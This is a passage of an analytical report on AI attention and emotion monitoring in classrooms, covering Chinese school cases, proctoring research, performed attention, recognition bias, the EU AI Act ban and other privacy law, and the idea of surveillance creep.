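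A sixth-grader who wore a concentration headband at school felt pressure from his parents. When a report showed low concentration, they rolled their eyes or made him face the wall and reflect on his mistakes. He also said his grades had improved since he started wearing the headband.

Sixth Tone's reporter interviewed a dozen students over two months, at schools with different systems. She visited Niulanshan, but Hangzhou No. 11 turned her away, so she found one of its students online and questioned another by text message. Students who agree to talk to a stranger about their school's cameras are probably unhappier than their classmates. Nobody recorded how much the Hangzhou students slept during breaks before the cameras were installed, and they may already have been doing so because they were tired.

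The interviews show that some students reacted this way. Zhang Haopeng of Hanwang, one of the suppliers, answered "They hate it" when Sixth Tone asked him what students thought of his product.

### Supervised exams

Researchers have studied exam supervision, or proctoring, much more carefully. A proctor may be a person in the room, a person watching by webcam, or software that flags suspicious behaviour. Some studies compare supervised students with unsupervised ones, and others compare supervision by camera with supervision by a person.

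*Do Human Proctors and Anxiety Affect Exam Scores in Open-book Online Exams?* (Sarmiento Barbieri, Chiang and Vázquez, 2024) reports the best experiment on being watched. Students in an economics course in Illinois took three midterm exams on their laptops, one in a classroom with a proctor and two unsupervised. The researchers randomly chose which exam each student took with the proctor. Among the 567 students who agreed to share their records, scores were on average 7.8 percent lower with the proctor present.

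Part of that drop is probably due to less cheating, because a proctor stops students from getting help from friends. But scores also fell more for anxious students, with each extra point on a five-point scale of test anxiety associated with a further fall of about 2.7 percent under supervision. At the average anxiety score of 3.0, that comes to about 8 percent, which is close to the whole drop. Anxiety is therefore a plausible cause, although anxious students may also have relied most on their friends.

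*Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* cites a pooled analysis of 49 studies that also found higher scores without a proctor. The difference was 0.20 standard deviations, enough to move an average test-taker to about the 58th percentile. That analysis cannot separate the effects of cheating from those of anxiety either.

McClure Brenchley, Merges and Sabourin (2026), in *Watching you watching me*, studied 112 students in three online psychology courses. In each course, one section took its first exam with online proctoring and the other took it without. Proctored students scored lower even when the exam was open-book and they were allowed to look up answers. Test anxiety statistically accounted for part of the gap. The study is small, and the sections may have differed in other ways.

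The largest survey, *The fear of big brother* (2022), followed 1,760 students in 105 courses at one faculty of a Dutch university during the pandemic. Students reported more test anxiety when an exam was proctored, but proctoring had no effect on their performance, how hard they found the exam or how tempted they were to cheat.

Teachers already watch their students, so studies that compare a camera with a person are more relevant to classrooms. Woldeab and Brothen (2019), in *21st Century Assessment*, compared 44 psychology students who took their final exam while a proctor watched remotely by webcam with 587 who took it at a supervised testing centre. Their average scores were almost identical, at 155 and 156 points out of 200. *Computer Testing, Formative or Summative, and Proctoring* likewise found no significant difference between remote and direct supervision of a Dutch medical test.

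The equal averages may hide harm to some students. Anxiety correlated with exam scores at −0.44 in the webcam group, compared with −0.17 across the whole sample. The more anxious half of the webcam group averaged about 145 points and the calmer half 162. But the group was tiny, its members had chosen the webcam, and the difference between the two correlations fell just short of statistical significance.

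Anxious students may also simply know less. Theobald, Breitwieser and Brod (2022), in *Test Anxiety Does Not Predict Exam Performance When Knowledge Is Controlled For*, used a learning platform's records to estimate what 309 medical students knew before a major exam. After accounting for that knowledge, they found that anxiety no longer predicted the result. This weakens the webcam finding more than the Illinois one, because the Illinois study compared each student's supervised exam with their unsupervised ones.

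Proctorio, a program that flags unusual head movements and wandering eyes, is the closest technical match to a classroom camera. Woldeab and Brothen (2021), in *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*, surveyed 237 students who had taken exams with it. Most agreed that these exams made them more anxious, but worry about being falsely accused of cheating had almost no correlation with their marks. Because every student had used the program, the study cannot show how the results would have differed without it.

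In the anonymous course evaluation, 22 students mentioned anxiety, worry or dislike of the software. Woldeab and Brothen describe this as 6.6 percent of the 332 students in the class, but only 155 filled in the evaluation, so the 22 were 14 percent of respondents. One of the 22 wrote that looking off into the distance "could be seen as cheating".

Of these results, the rise in anxiety probably applies best to lessons, because it appeared in the large Dutch survey as well as in smaller studies. The lower marks are a poor guide, since some of the drop comes from catching or deterring cheats, which has little equivalent in a lesson. An exam also lasts a couple of hours, while a classroom system may run all day for years. Students might get used to it, as Woldeab and Brothen expect them to with repeated low-stakes proctored tests, or they might never get the relief that comes with leaving an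 exam room.

### What pupils say and look up

Evidence from the United States covers a different kind of monitoring, in which software tracks pupils' searches, messages and screens. In *Hidden Harms* (2022), a survey by the American digital-rights organisation Center for Democracy and Technology, 89 percent of teachers said their school used such software.

In interviews by the Center for Democracy and Technology (2023), parents described a "chilling effect" on pupils' willingness to express themselves. Many said monitoring had changed their children's behaviour in the long term and eroded their trust in the school, often after staff had used the data carelessly. Some of these parents supported monitoring. These accounts are second-hand, and the interviews had no comparison group of unmonitored pupils.

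The loss of trust could easily happen in a classroom with cameras, because it followed from what staff did with the data, but the silence may not. A camera that counts raised heads doesn't record what a pupil asks, and Hanwang's system reported how often pupils answered questions, which gave them a reason to speak more. They might still answer only when they were sure they were right. In *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), a study of teachers' and pupils' views of classroom AI, one teacher said that teachers have to take away pupils' fear of making mistakes, and pupils worried about the pressure of an AI system judging them.

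### What students and parents accept

In opinion surveys, a majority often supports monitoring, though a large minority opposes it. In the 2021–22 school year, 63 percent of American high-school students and 63 percent of parents told the Center for Democracy and Technology that the benefits of online monitoring outweighed the risks. Education Week (2023) reported that a year later these shares had fallen to 52 percent of students and 55 percent of parents.

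Despite the decline, students and parents did not generally reject monitoring. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), the organisation's latest survey, found that between 49 and 68 percent of each group had been comfortable with it in every year since 2021–22. But while 87 percent of students said their school monitored online activity, only 50 percent of parents said so. Many parents were therefore giving an opinion about monitoring without knowing that it was happening to their own child.

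Parents were more worried about the collection of their children's biometric data. Sixty-nine percent were concerned about schools using AI to collect fingerprints or face scans to confirm identity, but only 48 percent were concerned about face recognition cameras that check who has entered the building. Such cameras also scan faces, so the 21-point gap seems to come from the stated purpose or simply the wording. For AI tools in class generally, 72 percent of parents but only 43 percent of teachers thought parents should be able to opt their child out in advance.

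None of these questions was about a camera that scores attention, and a person's answer can depend a lot on what they have seen. When the mother of the Niulanshan boy was asked whether the school should use the system, she said yes, because she hoped the school would keep a better eye on its students. Then her son showed her the photograph of pupils with coloured rectangles around their faces, and she said it looked like a prison.

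Students' reactions also depend on whether they know about the sensing. In the Australian experiment by Han and colleagues with mock-up systems, students' average agreement, out of 5, changed as follows when the video disclosed that a system was tracking gaze or emotion:

| Statement | Sensing not mentioned | Sensing disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| It is uncomfortable to think that my progress is observed | 3.26 | 4.33 |
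| I am worried about the system flagging that I am struggling | 2.70 | 4.00 |
| It would distract me to think that my progress was observed | 2.97 | 3.90 |
| The system could make my learning easier | 3.60 | 2.56 |
| The system would help so much that I don't really learn | 3.08 | 3.12 |

The last row matters because its ratings hardly changed. Students who simply disliked the second set of videos would probably have rated the system lower there too. The researchers had expected gaze tracking to bother students less than emotion recognition, but found no significant difference on any question. These were first reactions to imagined systems, and students might feel differently after a term with a real one.

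A few teachers in *Mind the Trust Gap* thought monitoring could motivate pupils. One with 28 years' experience said that pupils' fear of it depends on the teacher's personality and on whether the teacher and pupils trust each other. The evidence from China is more anecdotal. During the dispute over Nanjing, China Newsweek reported that many students felt constantly stared at, but it did not poll them.

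### Performed attention

When a school scores students on their posture, they have a reason to adopt the right posture whether or not they are listening. Keeping your head up is easier than following a difficult lecture, so a student who wants a better score will usually do that first. The score then rises but becomes a much weaker measure of attention. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

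In the hypothetical class of 50 below, 30 students are following the lesson and 20 are not, both before and after the university starts scoring raised heads.

| | Before scoring | After scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Heads up among the 30 who are following | 27 | 29 |
| Heads up among the 20 who are not | 6 | 18 |
| Head-up rate | 66% | 94% |
| Chance that a student with a raised head is following | 82% | 62% |

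The head-up rate has risen 28 points, although nobody is paying more attention. Before scoring began, a raised head was decent evidence that a student was following. Now it is almost worthless as evidence, because 60 percent of the class is following anyway. The two attentive students who now look up may be worse off if they had been looking down to take notes.

Hu Ling, the law professor in Shanghai, compared the classroom systems to the panopticon, a circular prison in which inmates never know when the guard is watching and so behave as if he always is. He argued that students under such a system only act as if they are behaving well. Better cameras would not solve this problem. He Tao pointed out that a student facing the lectern may be viewing something else on smart glasses.

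Emotion recognition also encourages people to change their expressions for the camera. Sixth Tone's reporter tried a face recognition system made for shops, which classed her as angry and 15 years older than she was. A sales manager suggested a bigger smile. The software then labelled her happy and got her age right, but it labelled her angry again as soon as she relaxed her face.

Zhang Haopeng replied that pupils who pretend to listen all day may end up listening. There is some sense in this, since a pupil who puts away a phone to look attentive has one less distraction. Teachers who tell a class to sit up and face the front rely on much the same idea. The sixth-grader whose grades improved would be an example if the headband caused the improvement.

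But the habit the student from Hangzhou described was staying awake in lessons and sleeping in the breaks. Students who form a habit because they are being watched may also drop it when the watching stops. Niulanshan's teachers used a second camera to check on classes because students noticed at once when someone looked through the window. *Computer Testing, Formative or Summative, and Proctoring* similarly says that exam software works mainly because students know it is there, and that they will eventually learn to evade it. If Zhang is right, pupils should still be listening after the school switches the cameras off, but no school is known to have checked.

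### Who bears the errors

These systems make more errors with some students than with others. A student at Hangzhou No. 11 said that the school's face recognition was particularly bad with girls, because it stopped recognising them when they changed their hairstyle or wore glasses. Lighting and the angle of the face slowed it further, which made the lunch queues very long for everyone. In a classroom that linked scores to faces, a girl whom the software failed to recognise could lose credit for the lesson or receive a classmate's score.

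He Shanyun of Zhejiang University gave the example of a silent student with a blank face and said Chinese students are usually more reserved than students from some other cultures. Software that rewards visible participation would mark such a student down for being quiet.

Evidence on ethnic bias in exam software is mixed. Woldeab and Brothen's 2021 study found that Proctorio gave non-white students slightly higher suspicion scores than white students, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against a large gap, but the study covered only one course and compared suspicion scores rather than error rates. Education Week reported that LGBTQ+ students said online monitoring led to discipline for them more often than for their peers.

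The student usually has to correct the error. Woldeab and Brothen cite a newspaper's interviews with students who had to clear their names by proving that the exam software was mistaken. An exam at least leaves a recording of a short, defined event, but the boy whose parents made him face the wall would have had little way to show that he had been concentrating on a given morning.

### A study of ordinary lessons

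To measure these effects directly, researchers could randomly assign classes to have no cameras, cameras that give the teacher only a class average, or cameras that report each pupil's score to teachers and parents. They would measure pupils' anxiety before the cameras were installed and several times over the year. They would also count how many questions pupils asked, how often they risked a wrong answer, and how many slept during breaks.

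The same study could test whether pupils perform attention. In the two groups with cameras, the system would film for a month without producing scores. During that month and after scoring began, researchers would privately ask pupils at random moments whether they were following the lesson. If a raised head predicted a "yes" much less well once scoring began, pupils would be performing. In the last term the school would switch the scoring off and tell pupils so, which would test Zhang's theory.

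A study of anxiety can be much smaller than a trial of learning. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of 0.3 standard deviations, researchers would need about 174 pupils per group if they assigned them individually. With classes of 40, and assuming that 5 percent of the variation in anxiety lies between classes, they would need about 13 classes per group:

174 × (1 + 39 × 0.05) / 40 ≈ 13

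Researchers would also need a questionnaire that others use. Woldeab and Brothen argue in *Students' Experiences with Online Proctoring* (2026) that research on proctoring has lacked a standard questionnaire, and they have developed a scale that others could adapt for lessons. Pupils and parents would have to be free to refuse, and an ethics board might reasonably not allow the group whose individual scores go to parents.

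Universities that are installing these systems could, at little cost, learn a lot about how monitoring affects students. Most cannot equip every building at once, so they could choose at random which classrooms get the systems first, then survey students in classrooms with and without them before equipping the rest.

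## What the law forbids and what it leaves open

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned software that infers emotions in schools and workplaces across all 27 member states. Most other countries rely on general privacy law or on rules about face recognition. Counting raised heads does not identify students or infer their emotions, so it is a borderline case under all these laws.

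### What the European ban covers

Article 5(1)(f) of the Act prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system to infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets each part of this ban. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

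The ban applies to the school as well as the supplier. If a teacher gave a general-purpose chatbot a photograph of the class and asked which pupils looked bored, the school would probably be breaking the law, even though nobody sold the chatbot for that purpose.

Suppliers may also be liable for functions that nobody switches on. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that the ban covers a product if it is capable of inferring emotions when sold. On that reading, Lenovo could not offer European schools its optional emotion module. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* calls the legal status of such secondary functions unclear.

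The Commission interprets "education institution" broadly, to cover public and private bodies at every level, online or in person, and the ban also protects applicants. A learner at home may choose a language app that reads emotions, but a school may not require its pupils to use it. By the same logic, parents could buy their child a concentration headband that the child's school could not use in lessons. Online tutoring companies are harder to classify, because the Commission usually identifies an education institution by its official accreditation and its power to award certificates.

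The ban covers only inferences from biometric data. The Act defines such data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, and the Commission includes faces, voices, posture, eye movements, heartbeats, typing rhythm and EEG. The ban applies whether or not the data could identify the person.

That last point is open to challenge. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that, under the Act's preamble, "biometric data" should be interpreted in light of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR defines the term more narrowly, covering only data that allows or confirms a person's unique identification. If the Court adopted that definition, the ban might not cover a camera that labelled anonymous faces "bored".

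The exceptions for medical and safety uses are narrow. The medical exception covers certified medical devices, such as those that help autistic students, but not general checks for stress, burnout or depression. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not qualify. A school must also show an explicit need, limit the system's scale and duration, and use the data for no other purpose. Taigusys's "problem student warnings", which screened whole classes for sadness and fear, would be very unlikely to meet these conditions.

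Kupiec argues that schools would struggle to meet the GDPR's accuracy requirement even with systems that do qualify. Personal data must be accurate enough for its purpose, and a school can hardly show that a record of somebody's feelings is accurate when nobody can check it.

Chapter XII of the Act sets the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. A supplier with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €3 million up to €210,000. Each country decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies, so a state school that broke the ban might pay nothing.

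### Weak science and unequal power

Recital 44, the part of the preamble that explains the ban, gives two reasons for it. The first is that the science behind emotion recognition is weak, with limited reliability, a lack of specificity and poor generalisation. The second is that employers and schools have power over the people they would monitor, which makes an intrusive system more likely to harm them.

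The rest of the Act supports Kupiec's view that the imbalance of power is the main reason for the ban, and that better software would not undo it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a call centre may use software to detect anger in its customers' voices but not its employees'. The science is equally weak in both cases, so if that had been the legislators' only concern, they would have had as much reason to ban the first use as the second.

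The recital still gives some support to commentators who think the ban rests on the weak science, since it begins with the scientific doubts and presents discrimination as a result of them. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, cited both weak science and discrimination in its December 2024 comments to the Dutch data protection authority. Campaigners who rely mainly on the scientific argument may find the ban harder to defend if the software improves.

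Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act contains no accuracy threshold, so a company could not defend itself in court by proving that its software was right 95 percent of the time. Only legislators can lift the ban, although the Act requires the European Commission to review the list of prohibited practices every year. So far the list has grown, and the Commission's *AI Act* page now shows nine prohibitions, including a new one on software that creates non-consensual sexual images.

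### Whether attention counts as an emotion

The Act's preamble gives eleven examples of emotions, such as happiness and amusement, but not attention. The Commission says the list is incomplete and that regulators should interpret "emotion" broadly. Its guidelines also state that an education institution may not use an emotion recognition system to infer students' interest and attention.

That example is slightly circular because it assumes that the system already counts as emotion recognition. A clearer example is the guidelines' statement that employers may not measure boredom unless a lack of concentration would be dangerous, as it would for someone handling hazardous chemicals. Employers would not need that exception if the ban did not cover concentration.

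In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) lists "an AI system that monitors the attention of students and/or teachers" as an example of a banned system.

A supplier could still argue in court that attention is a state of mind but not a feeling. The Act already excludes physical states such as fatigue, which can look much like boredom on camera. Until the Court rules, European schools would be wise to treat attention scores based on faces or brain signals as illegal.

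### Cases on both sides of the line

Systems outside the ban may still be "high-risk", which means they are legal but their suppliers and users must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in education, according to the National Law Review.

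The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help classify the cases below. The table covers cases where the results do not count towards marks, unless otherwise noted.

| What the system does | Status in the EU | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Infers interest or attention from faces, voices or EEG | Banned | The Commission treats this as inferring emotion |
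| Tracks gaze in an online exam to catch cheating | High-risk | It follows the eyes without inferring a feeling, but the ban applies if it also detects anxiety |
| Counts raised heads | Neither, if it only counts | The Act exempts the detection of obvious movements |
| Detects that a student is falling asleep | Neither | Fatigue is a physical state |
| Infers emotion from what a student writes | Neither | Text is not biometric data |
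| Reads emotion in role-play for trainee actors or teachers | High-risk | The ban does not apply if the results cannot affect evaluation or certification |
| Tracks clicks and mistakes in learning software | Neither | It supports learning and uses no biometric data |

The last row covers tools like Lumilo, so the law permits the kind of dashboard with the best evidence behind it.

The EU ban does not cover text, which leaves a large gap. Software can legally infer that a student is frustrated from the content of their messages, but not from the rhythm of their typing. The system tested in Quito used cameras, microphones and written work, but an EU university could use only its analysis of written work. As students do more of their work by chatting with AI tutors, schools may learn more about their moods from text than they could have from cameras.

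The exclusion of fatigue applies more clearly to drowsiness alarms in cars than to monitoring in classrooms. The alarm detects only that a driver is sleepy, but a school that took closed eyes as a sign of boredom would be inferring an emotion.

### Three legal positions for one head count

The guidelines do not mention the head-up rate. The preamble excludes the "mere detection" of readily apparent gestures or movements, including those of the head, unless a system uses them to infer emotions. Software that reports 88 raised heads is therefore probably legal, but if the Commission is right about attention, software that uses the same count to report that 93 percent of students are attentive probably falls under the ban.

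A university might try to get around the ban by relabelling the figure on its dashboard. The Commission has similarly warned that suppliers cannot avoid the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude". Regulators would presumably look at how the university used the figure. A neutral label would not help much if the university called in lecturers to explain why students were not paying attention.

The count would also become high-risk if a university used the rate to decide who may lead a course, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that monitor and evaluate people's performance at work. Software that used each student's raised head as part of a mark would probably be high-risk too, because the draft guidelines cover systems that determine grades counting towards a final result.

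Reporting only a class average would not make a system that reads individual faces legal. The 2025 guidelines exclude software that measures the general noise and mood of a crowd, but treat software that looks for many angry faces as inferring individual emotions. The 2026 draft takes the same approach to concert cameras that estimate an audience's mood from voices, faces and movements. The Hanoi system, which combines the emotions on separate faces into a score for the room, would therefore probably be illegal in an EU classroom. This rules out one of the compromises that people in the middle position favour, unless the software can measure a room's mood without inferring any individual's emotions.

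### Exam proctoring

Under the Act, software that monitors students for cheating during tests is high-risk, whether the test is online or in an exam hall. The draft guidelines exempt two kinds. One checks that the right person is taking the test and leaves any decision to a human proctor. The other analyses a student's typing and mouse movements to help a proctor who already suspects that student.

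The second exemption is hard to reconcile with the Act's rule that a system on the high-risk list cannot be exempt if it profiles people, because judging from behaviour whether a student is likely to be cheating looks very much like profiling.

Some proctoring software might fall under the ban. Kupiec argues that the ban applies when a program uses eye movements to attribute an intention to a student, such as an intent to look off-screen. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, but the Dutch data protection authority interprets it as covering intentions too, and the Commission's guidelines refer to "emotions or intentions". But the Commission also gives gaze tracking to detect unauthorised material as an example of a legal use, so a general ban on proctoring seems unlikely.

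Until December 2027 the main limits come from older law, and rulings on online exam monitoring have been mixed. Italy's data protection authority fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 in 2021, partly because students could not freely consent to software that processed their biometric data. A court in Amsterdam had allowed the University of Amsterdam to use online proctoring during the pandemic. In Ohio, a federal judge ruled in 2022 that Cleveland State University had carried out an unreasonable search by making a student show his bedroom on camera before a test.

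### Little sign of enforcement

Nearly two years after the European ban took effect, there appears to be no published fine or decision against a school or a supplier of classroom software under Article 5(1)(f). Regulators may have received complaints that they have not made public.

National authorities do most of the enforcing, and many were not ready. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) warned that this arrangement could make enforcement uneven. Citing the Parliament's research, Yicai reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had given the Commission their contact point for market surveillance. Authorities also could not impose fines for the first six months of the ban.

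A lack of cases could mean that schools obeyed the ban, or that they never wanted the software. Member states must report their fines to the Commission every year, but a survey of what European schools have bought would be more informative.

### Older privacy law

European regulators had already used the GDPR to stop some monitoring systems in schools. In Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, a secondary school used face recognition to take 22 pupils' attendance for three weeks. In August 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined the municipality 200,000 kronor (about €20,000). It found that the pupils could not freely consent because they depended on the school, and that the school could have taken attendance in less intrusive ways. The municipality had also failed to assess the risks properly.

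Two months later the French regulator, CNIL, objected to a plan to try face recognition at the gates of two secondary schools in Nice and Marseille, which it considered disproportionate because staff could check badges instead. In February 2020 a court in Marseille annulled the regional government's decision to run the trial.

The only ruling of this kind about emotions concerned a workplace. Hungary's data protection authority found in 2022 that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse emotions in recorded calls, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The authority ordered the bank to stop the analysis and stressed that employees were vulnerable. This reasoning resembles the second argument in Recital 44, and a regulator could have applied it to schools even without the AI Act.

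Britain has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU but has no equivalent of the ban. In October 2022 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations against immature emotion analysis technology, which it said might never work. The regulator explained how it might apply existing law but did not create a new offence. Its best-known action against a school since then was a 2024 reprimand of Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which had introduced face recognition to identify pupils for canteen payments without first assessing the risks.

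### Rules about identifying faces

The United States has no federal ban on emotion recognition in schools. New York State has gone furthest in restricting technology that identifies people. In September 2023 its education commissioner prohibited schools from buying or using face recognition, after a state study concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits. The order followed a long dispute over security cameras in the Lockport school district. Schools may still decide whether to use other biometric technology, such as fingerprint readers.

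Chinese rules also deal mainly with identification. In September 2019, Lei Chaozi, an education ministry official, responded to the camera controversies by saying that the ministry would restrict and regulate face recognition on campus. He also said that schools should collect as little student data as possible, but he set no penalties.

The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is much stronger. It treats biometric data and all data about children under 14 as sensitive. Organisations may process such data only for a specific purpose and when sufficiently necessary, and where they rely on consent, they must obtain it separately from any general agreement. For children under 14, a parent must consent. Article 26 limits cameras in public places to what public security requires, and organisations may not use the images for anything else without each person's separate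 consent.

Since June 2025, further measures on face recognition have required organisations to offer an alternative if one would serve the same purpose. A university that takes attendance by face would therefore normally have to let students sign in another way. The measures define face recognition as technology that identifies individuals by their faces, so they do not cover software that only counts heads or classifies expressions.

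### Which rules would have stopped the head-up rate

The table applies each set of rules to three practices, as if those rules had been in force where the practice took place. The judgements are estimates, since no court or regulator has ruled on most of these combinations.

| Rules | Reading pupils' expressions | Taking attendance by face | Head-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Banned | Allowed, possibly as high-risk | Banned only if it is used to infer attention |
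| GDPR, as applied in Sweden and France | Probably stopped | Stopped | Possibly stopped as unnecessary |
| British warning of 2022 | Discouraged | Not its subject | Discouraged at most |
| New York order of 2023 | Allowed if nobody is identified | Banned | Allowed |
| Chinese ministry's 2019 statement | Not its subject | Discouraged | Not its subject |
| China's personal information law | Needs separate consent if classrooms are public places | Needs separate consent | Needs separate consent if classrooms are public places |
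| China's 2025 measures | Allowed if nobody is identified | Needs consent and usually an alternative | Allowed |

The EU ban would have covered the Hangzhou school's expression labels and probably Jinhua's headbands, but whether it covers the head-up rate depends on how a university uses the rate. The GDPR is more promising because applying it does not require deciding what an emotion is. Recordings of recognisable students are personal data, so a university would have to show that it needed to process them. A regulator could ask why a camera had to count heads all day when an inspector could do it in one visit, much as CNIL asked why schools could not check badges. The university's best defence would be to use software that counted heads and immediately deleted the pictures, leaving very little personal data to object to.

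In China, the legality of classroom cameras depends largely on whether a classroom is a public place. Xu Jianzhen of China Pharmaceutical University defended his university's cameras in 2019 by arguing that it is. But Article 26 of the personal information law, which came later, would forbid a university to use images from a public place to manage teaching unless every student separately agreed. If a classroom is not a public place, a university could try to justify the monitoring as part of its duty to supervise teaching, and students would have to argue that it was unnecessary.

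Students at Nanjing University might therefore have had a case under Article 26, but no regulator is known to have considered the question there. The university said it ended the count for reasons related to teaching, so the legal question remains open.

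## How monitoring spread, and how far "surveillance creep" explains it

Critics of classroom monitoring often explain its spread as surveillance creep, the gradual extension of monitoring beyond what people originally accepted. Using the term is partly an accusation, but it is also a testable claim that people install equipment for one purpose and later use it for another. Some of the Chinese cases fit that claim, but the most famous ones mostly do not.

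### From Gary Marx to Bert-Jaap Koops

The American sociologist Gary Marx described the process in the mid-1980s. In *The Iron Fist and the Velvet Glove* (1986), he wrote that if totalitarianism ever came to the United States, it would probably build up gradually. He thought this was partly because monitoring people took less labor than before. Following a suspect used to take a detective's whole day, but with computers and cameras a few people could monitor a great many. In *The Surveillance Society*, a 1985 magazine article, he had written, "Inefficiency is losing its role as the unplanned protector of liberty." Marx did not think the outcome was inevitable, because people choose how to use technology.

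Others made the process sound harder to stop. Innes (2001) argued in *Control Creep* that vague fears about security were steadily carrying social control into new areas of life. Carrigan (2015) quotes a book by Mark Andrejevic, a media scholar who has also written on face recognition in schools, in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*. Andrejevic called function creep, the reuse of data for new purposes, "all but irresistible" because tools that predict which customers will change phone company can also be used to look for terrorists.

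In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen (2017) tested the idea on the history of the Danish police DNA database. Parliament created it in 2000 for serious crimes such as homicide, sexual assault and arson, and the police could not register people charged with burglary. Six months later, the database's first matches came from burglaries.

Police on the island of Bornholm had noticed that burglars left behind cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles. A new laboratory technique could extract DNA from traces of saliva, and a loophole in the law let police store unidentified traces from any crime scene. One burglar's DNA matched four stored traces, and that person eventually faced 44 charges. Other police districts copied the method, and in 2005 parliament agreed to let the police register burglars too.

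A plan to link the database with others across the European Union went much less smoothly. Some governments could not get a majority to support it, countries had recorded different parts of the genome, and their software was incompatible. Five years after the August 2011 deadline, the network was only partly working. Bøge and Lauritsen conclude that surveillance creeps only when people, laws and equipment fit together, which can take a lot of work.

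Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term but said nobody had written a paper about the concept itself, though Bøge and Lauritsen had come close. He defined function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in what a data-processing system is properly for. In other words, small changes look like more of the same but add up to a different kind of activity, which people should have had the chance to debate.

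Combining this definition with Bøge and Lauritsen's point that creep happens after installation gives five conditions:

- The system had a known and accepted purpose.
- Someone changed how it was used after installation.
- The new use differs in kind, not just in amount.
- The change was gradual enough for most people to miss.
- People could reasonably object to the new use. One test, which a university course glossary suggests in its entry *function creep*, is whether they would have accepted it at the start.

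At Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School, the canteen meets these conditions better than the classrooms do, because the school later used its lunch-payment system to tell parents what each pupil had eaten. A parent could welcome quicker payments without agreeing to a record of their child's diet.

Surveillance creep does not explain the school's attention scores, because Hikvision designed that system to monitor behaviour. It does not explain the Niulanshan case either, because the school there hid the purpose of Hanwang's camera from students but did not change that purpose.

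Nanjing University's head-up count could be classified as creep or not. The university asked for it in the tender, but students saw an upgrade for streaming and recording lectures. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, criticises definitions like Koops's because powerful people usually decide what counts as a system's purpose. Nanjing's stated aim of supporting teaching reform is so broad that almost any use of the figures would fall within it.

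Kornweitz goes further and argues that algorithmic systems are built to be repurposed, so creep is normal. He is probably right about how companies design and sell them. But if every change of use is creep by definition, the concept can't help explain why some schools extended their monitoring and others did not.

He also gives an example of harm that needs no change of use. When the United Nations World Food Programme announced a partnership with the American data company Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the government would suspect them of passing data to American agencies, although Palantir had no access to personal data. The Niulanshan student's fear that his score would affect his university place was a similar harm.

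### From a streaming camera to a penalty

The creep explanation suggests a sequence like this:

1. An institution installs cameras for another purpose, such as streaming lectures at Nanjing University.
2. The supplier includes analysis in the purchase, as in the Nanjing tender, which put head-up calculation into the classroom computers.
3. Alternatively, a company offers a free trial, as Hanwang did at Niulanshan.
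4. The software produces a figure before anyone has settled how to use it. A university in Shaanxi monitors its classrooms but has no rules for using the data in assessment.
5. Someone attaches a consequence to the figure. According to Gao Ming of Liaoning University, some universities give the head-up rate considerable weight in deciding who may lead a course.
6. After a protest, the institution drops the disputed output and keeps the equipment, as the Hangzhou school reportedly did with facial expressions.

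Price helps explain how streaming leads to analysis. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) uses the term "cost-lowering slippery slopes" for cases where one decision makes the next one cheaper. Sixth Tone's estimate for a 36-classroom school in 2019 came to about 38,000 yuan a room, while the computers with built-in analysis at Nanjing cost 7,000 yuan each. A university that valued a head-up rate at 10,000 yuan a room would pay 7,000 yuan for it but not 38,000. The comparison is rough, because the earlier estimate included servers and wiring that a university building streaming classrooms would pay for anyway.

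Once a figure exists, people may adjust their aims to suit it, which the political theorist Langdon Winner called "reverse adaptation". A dean who wants better teaching but receives a weekly head-up rate may start trying to raise that rate instead. In *An Ethics for the New (and Old) Surveillance*, a draft book chapter, Marx suggests asking whether an organisation is counting what is easy to measure instead of what is closer to its goal.

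Xiong Bingqi's criticism of smart classrooms fits this pattern. He writes that many lecturers still read from fixed slides and many universities still assess courses mainly by exams, so the equipment is easiest to use for discipline.

Habit may also play a part. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) warns that many small intrusions gradually accustom a society to being watched, and notes that cameras are now ordinary in classrooms. Other researchers cited by Bøge and Lauritsen similarly argue that moral standards shift once a system is in place. The Chinese evidence is mixed. Students at Niulanshan hardly thought about the three cameras in their classroom until a classmate explained what the cameras did, but in 2026, eight years after the Hangzhou controversy, a screenshot of a head-up rate still caused a national argument.

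No known case provides good evidence for the whole sequence. Nanjing comes closest, but the only evidence linking monitoring to marks there is one teacher's message, which the university contradicted.

Even a sequence that usually breaks down could affect many students. Suppose that half of all schools with cameras add analysis, half of those start reading the figures, and half of those attach a consequence:

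0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent

Out of 1,000 schools with cameras, 125 would penalise someone. A critic could therefore find many alarming cases, while a sceptic could truthfully reply that most schools penalised no one.

### Explanations that do not need creep

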